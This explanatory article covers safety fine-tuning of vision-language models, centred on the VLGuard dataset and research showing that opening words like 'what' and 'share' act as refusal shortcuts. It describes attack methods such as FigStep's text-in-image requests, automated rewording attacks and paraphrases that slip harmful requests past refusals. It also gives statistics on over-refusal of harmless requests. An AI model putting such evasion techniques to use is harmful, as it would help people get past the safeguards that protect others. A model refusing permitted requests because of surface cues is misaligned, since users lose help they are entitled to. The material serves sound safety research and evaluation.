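# Supervised safety fine-tuning of multimodal models: data coverage and spurious shortcuts

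## How models that see and read are trained to refuse

A vision-language model is a language model joined to an image encoder so that it can answer questions about pictures. People use these models to read charts, describe photographs and get advice about whatever they point a phone camera at. Developers want the model to refuse harmful requests and answer the rest. One common method is safety fine-tuning, in which developers further train an already working model on a fairly small set of example requests, each paired with the response they want. Harmless requests are paired with ordinary answers, and harmful ones with a refusal label, usually a stock apology.

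It is harder to know what a model learns from these examples than what they contain. The model may learn to recognise harm, but it may also learn to refuse requests with certain surface features. Both lead to the same responses on the training data but quite different ones elsewhere. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how images are fed into a language model, what the training optimises and how researchers measure the results.

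### From picture to tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector (a long list of numbers) and predicts the next token from the ones before it. A picture has no tokens, so a model that also takes pictures has to convert them into tokens. One widespread design goes back to LLaVA, a model with three parts that Liu, Li and colleagues described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023).

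The first part, the image encoder, cuts the picture into small squares called patches and produces a vector for each. The language model cannot use these vectors as they stand, because they come from a different network with its own way of representing things. So a second part, the projector, converts them. In LLaVA the projector is a single matrix $W$:

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v, \qquad Z_v = g(X_v)$$

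Here $X_v$ is the picture, $g$ is the encoder, $Z_v$ is the encoder's output, and $H_v$ is a series of vectors, each the same length as the vectors that represent words. The third part, the language model, takes in these "visual tokens" along with the tokens of the question and has no separate channel for images. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the Qwen2.5-VL models place the picture's vectors in the language model's context in the same way as word vectors.

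According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 cuts a picture of 896 by 896 pixels into patches of 14 by 14, which makes a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 patches. It then averages neighbouring patches to shrink the grid to 16 by 16, so the language model receives 256 visual tokens. The more recent Qwen3-VL keeps the three parts, but its projector is a small neural network that compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into one token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

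Developers usually train the projector first. Liu and colleagues froze the other two parts and trained $W$ alone on 595,000 captioned pictures. They then trained the projector and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers about pictures. The language model may already have had safety training on text by then, but that does not guarantee it will refuse unsafe requests that come with pictures. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which an image acts as a kind of foreign language that lets unsafe requests through.

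### What the training optimises

In supervised fine-tuning, the model gets a picture, a request and a target response. At each position in the target, the training program checks how much probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. Liu and colleagues write the probability of the whole response as a product:

$$p(X_a \mid X_v, X_{\text{instruct}}) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta(x_i \mid X_v, X_{\text{instruct},<i}, X_{a,<i})$$

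$X_a$ is the target response, $x_i$ is its $i$-th token, and $\theta$ is the set of numbers in the model that training can change. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the product of the probabilities the model gives to the target tokens, which is a sum with one term per token. A target token given probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one given probability 0.1 adds about 2.3. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce this sum. Only the response tokens count towards the loss, and the picture and the request serve as context.

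If the target response is "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that", the loss falls whenever the model makes those words more likely, regardless of what in the picture or the request led it to do so. The loss has no term that identifies which part of the request made it harmful.

A model that trained on refusals alone could bring its loss down by refusing everything. Developers therefore mix in retain data, meaning harmless or ordinary examples that preserve the model's usefulness. Chen and colleagues write the combined objective as

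$$\min_\theta \; \ell_u(\theta; D_u) + \gamma\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

where $D_u$ is the unsafe data, $D_r$ the retain data, and $\ell_u$ and $\ell_r$ the losses on each. The weight $\gamma$, zero or larger, sets how much the retain data matters. At zero, only the refusals count. As it grows, the pull towards ordinary answers gets stronger.

The content of $D_r$ probably matters as much as its weight. $D_r$ can consist of harmless requests from a safety dataset or general tasks unrelated to safety, and the choice affects what the model has to learn. If every retain example is a plain question about a holiday photograph, a model can satisfy both halves of the objective by distinguishing holiday photographs from everything else.

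Preference training uses two responses to the same request, one chosen and one rejected, and makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. SPA-VL, a large preference dataset, has a chosen and a rejected response for each picture and question.

### Where the harm sits

A text-only request can be judged by its text, but a request with an image must be judged by the text, the image and the two together. *HoliSafe* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests into five image-text combinations, four of them harmful.

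The easiest combination to understand is harmful text with a harmless image. Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026), in *VLSU*, give the example of a picture from a chemistry textbook beside a question about making poison. The text alone makes this request harmful. If the user asks instead what the mixtures on the page could create, the model should give a helpful answer.

Two more of the five combinations pair a harmful image with either harmful or harmless text. For example, a photograph of a theft in progress may come with the question "How is he doing that?", which is harmless in most settings but here is a request for instructions on stealing. If the text already describes the theft, a fault known as visual leakage, the model can recognize the harm without using the image.

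In the fourth combination, the text and the image are each harmless but dangerous together. *Multimodal Situational Safety* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how to practise running. If the image shows a clean walkway, the model should give tips. If it shows the edge of a cliff, the model should warn the user of the danger, and a stock apology would be an odd response.

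The fifth combination is harmless throughout, and a dataset needs it to show the model when to answer.

All of this depends on what counts as harmless, which researchers have to define themselves. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) treats a text in its benchmark as safe if it contains no violence, pornography, hate speech or discriminatory remarks and does not openly encourage illegal or dangerous acts. Palaskar and colleagues add a middle grade, "borderline", for material that touches on a harmful subject without any intent to do harm, as a history lesson might. They grade the image, the text and the combination separately, which allows 27 patterns of grades. In practice 17 occurred; for instance, no combination containing a clearly unsafe text was graded safe. Of their 8,187 examples, 3,312 are borderline combinations, which a model should answer with care under their scheme.

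### Keeping score

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, so a lower rate is safer. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses this term only for requests altered to get past a model's defences, and reports a separate baseline rate for unaltered ones. Papers on safety fine-tuning, including the one by Chen and colleagues, often use the term for both.

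Success rates are also not comparable if they are based on different numbers of tries per request. When Chen and colleagues put several versions of a request to a model, they count a success if any one of the responses is unsafe. If each try succeeded independently one time in five, three tries would succeed at least once about 49% of the time. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give an extreme case in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, where a request that succeeds one time in a hundred has a 0.98 probability of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

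A person or program must then decide which answers are harmful. The simplest method is string matching, in which a program looks for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts every response without one as harmful. This method can wrongly count a rambling reply as harmful when it never touches the harmful subject, or count a reply as safe when it apologises and then does what the user asked.

The alternative to string matching is a judge model, which reads the response and decides whether the attack succeeded. Lee and colleagues scored models both ways. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average attack success rate on their benchmark was 95.9% by string matching, 94.0% with Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge, 91.2% with GPT-4o and 79.1% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, it was 95.8% by string matching and 74.6% with Claude. The gap between the two models was therefore 0.1 points by string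 matching and 4.5 points with Claude as judge.

Judge models also misclassify responses. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared several judge models with the majority votes of human raters on 596 responses. A classifier built for the task caught 97% of the harmful responses, but about one in six of the responses it flagged was harmless. Three general chat models mostly raised fewer false alarms but caught only between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses.

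Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for what such errors do. Let $\alpha$ be the true share of harmful answers, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and FPR the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. On average the measured rate is then

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46 because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems' answers. When the true rate $\alpha$ is zero, the measured rate equals the judge's false-alarm rate, so the judge's errors may explain a gap of a few points between two nearly safe models.

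Chen and colleagues combine the two approaches. They first set aside the refusals, then have a judge model decide whether each remaining response relates to the harmful request, and count every related one as unsafe. This avoids counting rambling, unrelated replies as unsafe. It could still count a relevant warning as unsafe if the first step did not class it as a refusal.

Attack success rate has a bigger flaw that even a perfect judge would not fix. A model that meets every request with the same apology never gives a harmful answer, so it gets the best possible score, zero, even though it is useless.

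The second measure is therefore over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. Chen and colleagues call the problem over-prudence. The apologising model scores 100%, the worst possible result. Zhou and colleagues address the same problem by having half of their benchmark's 1,960 pairs show a situation in which it is safe to help, so a model that always answers or never answers would score about 50%.

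Improving one measure can worsen the other. When Palaskar and colleagues changed only the instructions they gave to Gemini 1.5, its refusals of borderline requests fell from 62.4% to 10.4%, but its refusals of unsafe requests also fell, from 90.8% to 53.9%. Neither measure accounts for what *DUAL-Bench* (2025) calls safe completion, in which a model helps with the harmless part of a request and leaves out the rest. The best of the 18 systems in that benchmark did this 12.9% of the time.

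### Shortcuts and coverage

The standard example of a shortcut comes from image classification. A program has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in most of its training photographs the waterbirds have water behind them. The bird determines the right answer, so it is the core feature. The background is a spurious feature because it is associated with the answer in the training data but doesn't determine it. That association is called a spurious correlation. If the program classifies by the background, it has learned a shortcut and will misclassify a waterbird photographed on land.

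*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, distinguishes two sources of spurious correlations. Some exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water. Others come from how the data was collected, as when the pictures of one kind of bird happen to carry a signature. Safety datasets are vulnerable to the second kind. If the writers of harmful requests favour one phrasing and the writers of harmless requests favour another, the phrasing predicts the refusal label. Chen and colleagues draw this parallel, treating a content word such as "crime" as a core feature of a request and the question's opening word as a spurious one.

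*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formally defines a feature as spurious if it provides information about the answer beyond what the core feature provides, in training but not in deployment. This definition is stricter than ordinary usage. A clear view of the bird is enough to determine the answer, so the background adds no information and is not spurious under this definition, even though a model may still rely on it.

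The usual explanation for why models learn spurious features is that these features tend to be simpler, and large models tend to learn simple patterns first. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) presents this explanation using the example of boats on blue backgrounds. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the answer from how available it is to the model, and finds that vision models can be more sensitive to non-core features than those features' predictive value justifies.

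A shortcut is hard to spot from ordinary test scores because the correlation it relies on holds in both the training data and test data from the same source. To expose it, a researcher has to break the correlation, for example by showing the model a landbird in front of a lake.

Coverage is the range of harms, wordings, image-text combinations and output forms in the training data. Broader coverage can weaken shortcuts. For example, adding a few landbirds by the lake to the training set would make the background a less reliable guide to the type of bird. Thin coverage can also cause failures without a shortcut, because the model never saw a certain kind of request. Lee and colleagues count two of the five image-text combinations in SPA-VL and three in VLGuard, another safety training set. Their own dataset of 14,246 examples covers all five.

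Filling the gaps is slow, especially for requests whose text and image are harmless separately but dangerous together. For part of the benchmark in *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output*, the researchers gave GPT-4o 2,000 pictures and had it draft such questions. It produced 1,019, which an automatic check of the text alone reduced to 964. After human review, 102 remained, about one for every twenty pictures.

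## VLGuard: near-perfect refusal from 2,000 images

VLGuard was the first public dataset for the safety fine-tuning of vision-language models, and its training set has only 2,000 images. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues introduced it in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (ICML 2024). They took a model that answered most of the harmful requests in their test set and trained it for less than an hour on VLGuard and some ordinary examples. The model then refused nearly all of those requests. Other researchers have since used VLGuard both as training data and as a baseline.

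### Learning to see weakens refusals

LLaVA-1.5 is built on Vicuna, a language model that already refuses many harmful requests. Training Vicuna to handle images has the side effect of changing its weights, and Zong and colleagues began the project by testing how this affects refusals. They gave the same text-only questions to Vicuna and to the LLaVA model built on it.

One test was XSTest, which has 200 harmful questions and 250 harmless ones that look harmful, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. Vicuna-7B answered 9.5% of the harmful questions, while LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model built on it, answered 26.5%. For the 13B versions, the rates were 5.5% and 10.0%. MiniGPT-v2, another vision-language model, answered 16.5%, compared with 3.0% for the Llama-2 model it is built on.

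These figures come from string matching. The researchers also scored the answers with Llama Guard, which classifies text as safe or unsafe. By that measure, the 7B model rose from 1.5% to 11.0%, while the 13B model stayed at 1.0%. The evidence of erosion on XSTest is therefore stronger for the smaller model.

LLaVA-1.5-7B also answered more of the harmless questions, 91.2% against Vicuna's 74.0%. The share of harmless questions answered exceeded the share of harmful ones by 64.5 points before vision training and 64.7 points after it. On this test, the model seems to have become more likely to answer both kinds of question while keeping its ability to tell them apart, though the paper describes the change as forgetting safety alignment.

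Bad training data was an obvious possible cause. Much of the data came from other language models, and Llama Guard flagged 247 of LLaVA's training samples as unsafe, including sexual material, insults to religions and successful attempts to get around a chatbot's rules. Those samples were well under 0.1% of the data, though Llama Guard probably missed some. Zong and colleagues removed the flagged samples and retrained the models. The 7B model's rate on harmful XSTest questions fell from 26.5% to 22.5%, still far above Vicuna's 9.5%. The 13B model recovered more of its loss. Its rate fell from 10.0% to 6.5%, compared with 5.5% before fine-tuning. The test has only 200 questions, so the 7B model's four-point drop amounts to eight questions.

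Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind HoliSafe, filtered more strictly in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* They removed every example whose text was flagged by a newer Llama Guard or whose image was flagged as sexual by a detector, then trained Llama-2 Chat 7B on the rest. Harmful answers on text-only benchmarks still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. The model's average score on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and languages stayed at 51.4%, so vision training had weakened refusals without much harm to other skills.

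Lee and colleagues also looked for where in the network the damage occurs. Earlier research had linked layers 6 to 14 of the language model to refusals. When they froze those layers during vision training, the text-only attack success rate was 41.3%, compared with 58.6% when they froze nothing and 61.6% when they froze the layers above instead. Layers 6 to 14 evidently matter, but most of the damage occurred even when they were frozen.

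In *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024) labelled 1,800 answers by hand and also found that each of three vision-language models gave more harmful answers than its own language backbone. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the difference was 6 percentage points on plain questions and 27.5 points on questions with added text meant to defeat refusals. The 6-point figure is rough because the plain set had only 40 questions.

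*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model, also refused less after fine-tuning on harmless medical questions or general instructions. Almost any further training could therefore weaken refusal, with or without images, and vision training involves an especially large amount of it.

*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, February 2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on openly harmful data, photographs of faces paired with racist answers. The model was then asked ordinary questions unrelated to race, and a judge model scored the worst of three answers from 0 (no problem) to 100. The average score rose from 1.37 to 70.71 on questions with pictures and reached 41.19 on text-only questions.

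With a much smaller adapter, which has fewer trainable parameters, the scores were 39.12 with pictures and 1.19 without. A text-only test would have missed nearly all of that damage. If ordinary vision training works the same way, the text-only comparison of Vicuna with LLaVA understates the problem. Gulati and Raval also report a score of 39.12 when only a tenth of the training data was harmful. Both this score and its margin of error are identical to those for the small adapter, so one of the two results may be a misprint.

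A further round of training on about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated subject substantially but incompletely repaired the model, lowering the score from 70.71 to 40.79. This dataset was about the size of VLGuard.

Researchers disagree about whether such training has to teach refusal again or only reconnect the refusal behavior a model already has. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for reconnection in *MMAligner*. They posed 972 harmful requests first as text and then with an image carrying part of the meaning. Refusal rates fell in all six models they tried, from 82.0% to 49.8% in Qwen2.5-VL and from 83.0% to 57.0% in GPT-5.4-mini.

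They then used text-only requests to find the direction in which a model's internal state moves when it refuses. Pushing the state in that direction while the model processed a harmless request with a picture made it refuse 68% to 92% of the time, depending on the model. An equal push in the opposite direction, or at right angles, produced refusals at most 18% of the time. The refusal mechanism therefore still works when a picture is present, but harmful requests with pictures often fail to trigger it.

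If that is right, it would help explain why a small dataset can have such a large effect, because the training only has to link a new kind of input to a response the model already has. It doesn't explain why LLaVA was also worse than Vicuna on text-only requests.

Erosion is worse in some models than in others. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reports a refusal rate of at least 97% for Qwen3-VL-8B under all eight image conditions, compared with 77% to 91% for the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B. However, the newer model's refusal rate on harmless requests ranged from 2.0% with text alone to 42.9% under one image condition.

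### How GPT-4V wrote the dataset

Cleaning the data had not been enough, so Zong and colleagues tried to teach refusal directly. They took 2,000 training images from five existing collections: 900 from Privacy Alert, which contains Flickr photographs marked as private or public; 500 from Hateful Memes; 300 from a set showing objects such as weapons and cigarettes; 200 from a set of deceptive advertisements; and 100 from a set of political memes.

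GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model at the time, did the rest under a single set of instructions:

1. It classified the picture as harmful or harmless.
2. For a harmful picture, it chose a category of harm, wrote one question or instruction about the picture, and wrote a refusal with an explanation.
3. For a harmless picture, it wrote two questions. One was an ordinary question about the content, with an answer. The other was a question that OpenAI's usage policy would not allow it to answer, with a refusal.

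The paper reports 977 harmful and 1,023 harmless pictures in the training set. A table in its appendix reverses these counts, and the table's subcategories add up to 1,023 harmful pictures. Either way, the total is about 3,000 pairs. Every picture contributes exactly one refusal, so 2,000 pairs are refusals and only about 1,000 are ordinary answers.

VLGuard's four categories of harm are privacy, risky behaviour, deception and hateful speech. Risky behaviour, which includes violence, sexual content, politics and professional advice, accounts for 612 of the 1,023 harmful images in the appendix table, while deception accounts for only 55.

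The categories also follow company policy, mainly OpenAI's, so they include a lot that many people would not call dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether to buy the health supplements shown in an advertisement. The fine-tuned model declines to give medical advice and suggests seeing a healthcare provider.

In VLGuard, each harmless picture appears once with an answer and once with a refusal, so the model has to use the wording of the question to decide which to give. Harmful pictures appear only with refusals, so the model can ignore the question once it has recognised the picture. None of them comes with a question that deserves an answer, such as a request to explain why a meme is offensive. VLGuard also leaves out cases like the runner at the cliff edge, where only the combination of picture and text is dangerous.

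### Two ways to add it

Zong and colleagues tried two ways of using the data. In post-hoc fine-tuning, they trained a finished vision-language model further on VLGuard plus "retain data", 5,000 examples drawn at random from the model's original training data. For LLaVA-1.5-7B this took less than an hour on two A100 GPUs, so anyone with a downloaded model and modest equipment could do it.

Mixed fine-tuning adds VLGuard to the full set of ordinary vision examples and repeats that stage of the model's training. VLGuard made up about 0.3% of the data for LLaVA and 0.1% for MiniGPT-v2. Mixed fine-tuning suits a developer who is building a model anyway.

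The VLGuard test set has 558 harmless pictures, each with one harmless and one harmful request, and 442 harmful pictures. Ten vision-language models of the period all did badly on it before any safety training, and even the most cautious answered more than 60% of the harmful requests about harmless pictures. The table gives the results for three models before and after fine-tuning. FigStep is a separate test from another team that puts the harmful request inside the picture as text. The first four columns of figures are attack success rates. In the last column, higher is better.

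| Model | Harmful request, harmless picture (%) | Harmful picture (%) | FigStep (%) | XSTest, harmful (%) | XSTest, harmless questions answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | 87.46 | 72.62 | 90.40 | 26.50 | 91.20 |
| post-hoc | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 6.00 | 80.80 |
| mixed | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 4.00 | 82.40 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, original | 80.65 | 55.88 | 92.90 | 10.00 | 85.20 |
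| post-hoc | 1.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 77.20 |
| mixed | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 84.00 |
| MiniGPT-v2, original | 88.17 | 87.33 | 93.60 | 16.50 | 88.80 |
| post-hoc | 5.19 | 12.37 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 81.20 |
| mixed | 6.27 | 10.18 | 0.00 | 4.00 | 84.00 |

After post-hoc training, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered five of 558 requests (0.90%) and, for harmful pictures, one of 442 (0.23%). MiniGPT-v2 also improved a great deal, but after the same training it still answered about one in eight requests about harmful pictures.

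The XSTest results show that the training did more than restore refusals. Vicuna-7B, the language model LLaVA started from, answered 9.5% of the harmful questions and 74.0% of the harmless ones. After post-hoc training, LLaVA answered fewer harmful questions (6.0%) and more harmless ones (80.8%) than Vicuna-7B.

Ordinary usefulness hardly changed. With GPT-4V as the judge, the 7B model's answers to harmless requests beat GPT-4V's own 18.8% of the time before post-hoc training and 19.0% after. Three human raters also compared answers to 30 harmless and 30 harmful examples, without knowing which model had written which. They preferred the post-hoc version in 55% of the harmless cases and more than 90% of the harmful ones. These results are the basis for the "(almost) no cost" in the paper's title.

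How often the fine-tuned model refuses harmless questions depends on the retain data, the ordinary examples mixed in with VLGuard. When Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard alone, it refused every harmful question in XSTest but answered only 41.6% of the harmless ones, down from 91.2%. Adding 5,000 ordinary LLaVA examples raised this to 80.8%, but the model then also answered 6.0% of the harmful questions.

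VLGuard contains two refusals for every ordinary answer, so the over-refusal is perhaps unsurprising. Its roughly 1,000 ordinary answers are replies to plain questions about pictures, and they evidently did little to stop the model from refusing text questions that merely sound violent. More surprisingly, the extra data did not need to include pictures. When the researchers used 5,000 text-only examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, the model answered 81.1% of the harmless questions.

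The standard tests of usefulness did not detect the over-refusal. The model trained on VLGuard alone averaged 61.57 on two visual question-answering benchmarks, compared with 61.42 for the original model. Questions about science diagrams or everyday photographs rarely sound dangerous, so a model can do well on these benchmarks while refusing more than half of XSTest's harmless questions.

Lee and colleagues trained their own Llama-2 model on VLGuard alone after the vision stage. Harmful answers fell below 1% on average, with and without pictures, but the model refused 73.2% of XSTest's harmless questions. Its score on MME, a test of visual perception and reasoning, fell from 61.2% to 2.0%. These side effects are much worse than any in Zong and colleagues' ablation, so the harm from leaving out the retain data seems to vary a lot between models.

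Mixing VLGuard into the vision stage preserved the model's usefulness. Refusals of harmless questions stayed at 21.2%, and scores on visual benchmarks barely changed. But the model still gave harmful answers to 48.6% of the requests in WildJailbreak, a text-only set of requests disguised to get past refusals. It also failed 39.5% of the time on the benchmark from *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output*, which tests the combinations that VLGuard leaves out.

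### A test set made like the training set

VLGuard's training and test images come from the same five datasets, and GPT-4V wrote the requests for both under the same instructions. VLGuard keeps each dataset's original split between training and test images, so the model had not seen the test images before. But a shortcut based on GPT-4V's phrasing, or on a visual style usually paired with a refusal, would work just as well on the test set.

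The labels also contain errors. One researcher labeled 100 samples without seeing GPT-4's labels and disagreed with 19 of those labels. Of the 50 samples GPT-4 had labeled unsafe, the researcher considered eight safe. If the test set's labels are about as reliable, a model that refuses all but one of the set's 442 harmful images matches GPT-4V's labels more closely than a person would, and some of those refusals are probably over-refusals.

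The near-zero figures do show that a few thousand examples can make a model reproduce GPT-4V's refusals on new pictures and requests made the same way. That is useful, because none of the ten models in the original comparison came close. Tests from other sources are needed to show how far the result extends beyond such examples.

Some of those tests are encouraging. On FigStep, which has a different origin from VLGuard, LLaVA's rate fell from 90.4% to zero, which text-only safety data did not achieve. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, mixed training cut harmful answers on MM-SafetyBench, another independent test with pictures, from 96.4% to 0.4%. The training must have taught the model something that applies beyond VLGuard's five collections.

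It is less clear what that something is. Every request in FigStep is harmful, so a model that refused any picture of a written list would also get a perfect score. One of the paper's examples gives some reason to worry about this. The picture is a list headed with a phrase about recruiting people for terrorism, but the fine-tuned model refuses because, it says, the image describes an illegal trade in human organs. The researchers may have pasted in the wrong answer. If they didn't, the model misread the picture but still refused, and string matching would count that as a success.

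Repeatedly reworded requests were harder to refuse. Zong and colleagues ran an automated attack in which a second language model rewrites a harmful request until it gets an answer or runs out of tries. The attack succeeded in 62% of cases against the original LLaVA-1.5-7B, 34% against the post-hoc version and 20% against the mixed version. Both versions improved on the original, but their rates were still far above the figures below 1% on VLGuard's own test. Part of the difference reflects a stronger attack with many tries. Another part may come from the wording of the training questions, since Chen and colleagues later found that the questions' opening words alone strongly predict whether a refusal follows.

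## Opening words that decide whether a model refuses

In VLGuard's training set, the word "what" opens more than 80% of the harmless requests paired with an ordinary answer, while "share" opens only harmful requests. Chen and colleagues counted these opening words for *Safety Mirage* (ICLR 2026), then tested whether models trained on VLGuard relied on them.

The imbalance probably arose because GPT-4V wrote the requests. An ordinary question about a picture naturally begins with "what", while a request that breaks a company's rules is more likely to be an instruction or a plea for help. Neither "what" nor "share" makes a request harmful or harmless, since people can ask what would hurt someone or ask a friend to share a recipe.

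A model could often decide correctly whether to refuse a request by using only its opening word. Suppose a training set has 1,000 harmless requests, of which 800 open with "what", and 2,000 harmful ones, of which 100 do. A model that refuses every request that doesn't open with "what" would answer 800 of the harmless requests and refuse 1,900 of the harmful ones. It would be right on 2,700 of the 3,000 requests, or 90%, compared with 67% for a model that refuses everything.

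Such a rule also reduces the training loss. A model that gave refusal the same probability every time would do best with two thirds, the share of requests that are harmful, and the choice between refusing and answering would then add about 0.64 to the loss per request. Using the opening word as well could reduce that to about 0.32, leaving only half of the loss on that choice to train the model to use the rest of the request or the picture.

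### Rewording the test requests

Chen and colleagues paraphrased requests from VLGuard's test set so that the harmful ones opened with "what" and the harmless ones with "share". They tested the original LLaVA-1.5-7B and a version with VLGuard mixed into its training, following Zong and colleagues' method. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer to a harmful request and how often it refused a harmless one.

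| Requests | Original LLaVA-1.5-7B (%) | With VLGuard mixed in (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, original wording: harmful answers | 64.25 | 0.23 |
| Harmful, one "what" version | 74.43 | 24.66 |
| Harmful, three "what" versions, any success counts | 90.27 | 54.98 |
| Harmless, original wording: refusals | 0.36 | 4.48 |
| Harmless, one "share" version | 0.36 | 91.76 |

The safety-trained model answered 1 of the 442 harmful requests harmfully in their original wording and 109 after a single rewording. It refused 25 of the 558 harmless requests in their original wording and 512 when they began with "share". One of the requests it refused asked it to share what type of drink was in a picture.

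The paper's text gives 29% for the single rewording, but its table gives 24.66%. The safety-trained model failed to refuse 29.86% of those requests, so the 29% may include rambling answers unrelated to the request.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in eight LLaVA models trained on VLGuard, which differed in size, in how the data was added, and in how many parameters the training could change. With three rewordings, the models gave harmful answers to between 42% and 69% of harmful requests. With a single "share" version, they refused between 76% and 95% of harmless ones.

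Rewording also weakens the evidence that VLGuard training generalises well to MM-SafetyBench and FigStep. After three "what" versions of each question, the mixed model's rate of harmful answers rose from 0.60% to 48.81% on MM-SafetyBench and from zero to 20% on FigStep, so its earlier success depended partly on how the questions began.

### Separating the word from the rewording

The original LLaVA model's result is a problem for this interpretation. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 64.25% to 90.27%, even though it had no VLGuard training and so could not have learned VLGuard's association between "what" and answering. Something in the test therefore raises the rate even without the shortcut.

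Part of the rise comes from giving the reworded version three tries and the original wording only one. If each "what" version succeeded independently 24.66% of the time, at least one of three would succeed about 57% of the time. The measured rate for the safety-trained model is 54.98%, so extra tries can account for the whole difference between one rewording and three. They can't account for the rise from 0.23% with the original wording to 24.66% with one rewording, because three independent tries at 0.23% would produce a success only about 0.7% of the time.

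The one-try figures are therefore a better guide. With a single rewording, the safety-trained model's rate rose by 24 points and the original model's by 10. Most of the original model's rise came from an 8-point drop in irrelevant answers, while its refusals fell by only 2 points.

However, the original model refused only 25 harmful requests before the rewording and 16 after, a drop of 36%. The safety-trained model's refusals fell from 441 to 310, a drop of 30%. The original model's counts are too small for a firm comparison, but the rewording may have made the requests easier for any model to answer.

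The rewording may have had its effect by making the requests milder. Turning a demand into a question can remove some of the harm, and one of the reworded requests that Chen and colleagues analyse would pass for an ordinary marketing question without its picture. Their judge model is instructed to assess whether an answer is detailed, well organised and relevant to the question and the picture, but not whether it is harmful, so it would count a harmless answer to a softened question as a successful attack.

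Chen and colleagues partly address these problems with a control. They gave the safety-trained model the same number of paraphrases that did not begin with "what", and these remained ineffective however many they tried. With "what", the success rate approached 90% as the number of paraphrases grew. Neither extra tries nor paraphrasing in general can explain that difference. The control is less useful for ruling out milder wording as the explanation, because a "what" question may be gentler than other paraphrases of the same request.

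The results for harmless requests are much harder to explain away, because they involve one try and measure only whether the model refuses. The original LLaVA refused two of the 558 requests both before and after the rewording, so "share" had no visible effect on a model without the safety training. Another version, which Chen and colleagues retrained on LLaVA's ordinary data with unsafe examples removed, was also unaffected. The reaction to "share" evidently comes from VLGuard's refusals rather than from more training alone.

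The model could still be reacting to the grammar of the request, since "share" opens an instruction and "what" usually opens a question. To isolate the effect of the word, Chen and colleagues replaced one token at a time with a blank placeholder, leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. Replacing "what" in a harmful request sharply raised the probability of a refusal, and replacing "share" in a harmless one lowered it. This is more direct evidence than the paraphrases that the word itself affects the response. However, a sentence missing its first word is an unusual input, and removing "share" also removes the sign that the sentence is an instruction.

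They also blurred the pictures, added noise to them or altered their colours. The mixed model's rate of harmful answers after three rewordings stayed between 54.08% and 54.98%, and its refusal rate for "share" requests stayed between 90.86% and 91.76%. The shortcut therefore does not depend on fine details of the image. The test is weaker evidence of whether the model uses what the picture shows, since a slightly blurred knife is still recognisable as a knife.

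The evidence supports a strong influence of the opening word, particularly towards refusal, but the mixed model must also have used other features of the text or picture. On a single try, it still refused 70% of the harmful requests reworded to begin with "what", whereas a model that answered every request beginning with that word would have refused none. Some of the other features it used may be relevant to harm.

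The most direct test of the cause would be to rewrite VLGuard so that each opening word is equally common in harmful and harmless requests, and then retrain the model. Chen and colleagues instead switched to a training method without refusal labels, which weakened the effect but also changed much else.

For text-only models, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) did change the data in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They observed that a harmful request contains a lot of harmless language, and that training teaches the model to associate all of it with refusal. A request for help with a fake testimonial video, for instance, includes "Can you help me" and the idea of making a video. They used GPT-4o to remove the harm from the training requests while keeping the rest. A Llama 3 model without refusal training refused 3.63% of these cleaned-up requests. It refused all of them after fine-tuning on refusals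 alone, and 71.37% after fine-tuning with most of the training weight on ordinary examples.

They then made 248 harmless training examples from the cleaned-up requests and used them in place of about 22,000 general ones. The model fine-tuned with the general examples refused 95.75% of a set of school mathematics problems, while the model fine-tuned with the 248 new ones refused 0.99%. On a harder set of harmless requests that sound harmful, refusals fell from 99.85% to 59.21%. The model became slightly less safe. Its attack success rate on one benchmark rose from 1.36% to 7.95%, compared with 85.71% before any fine-tuning.

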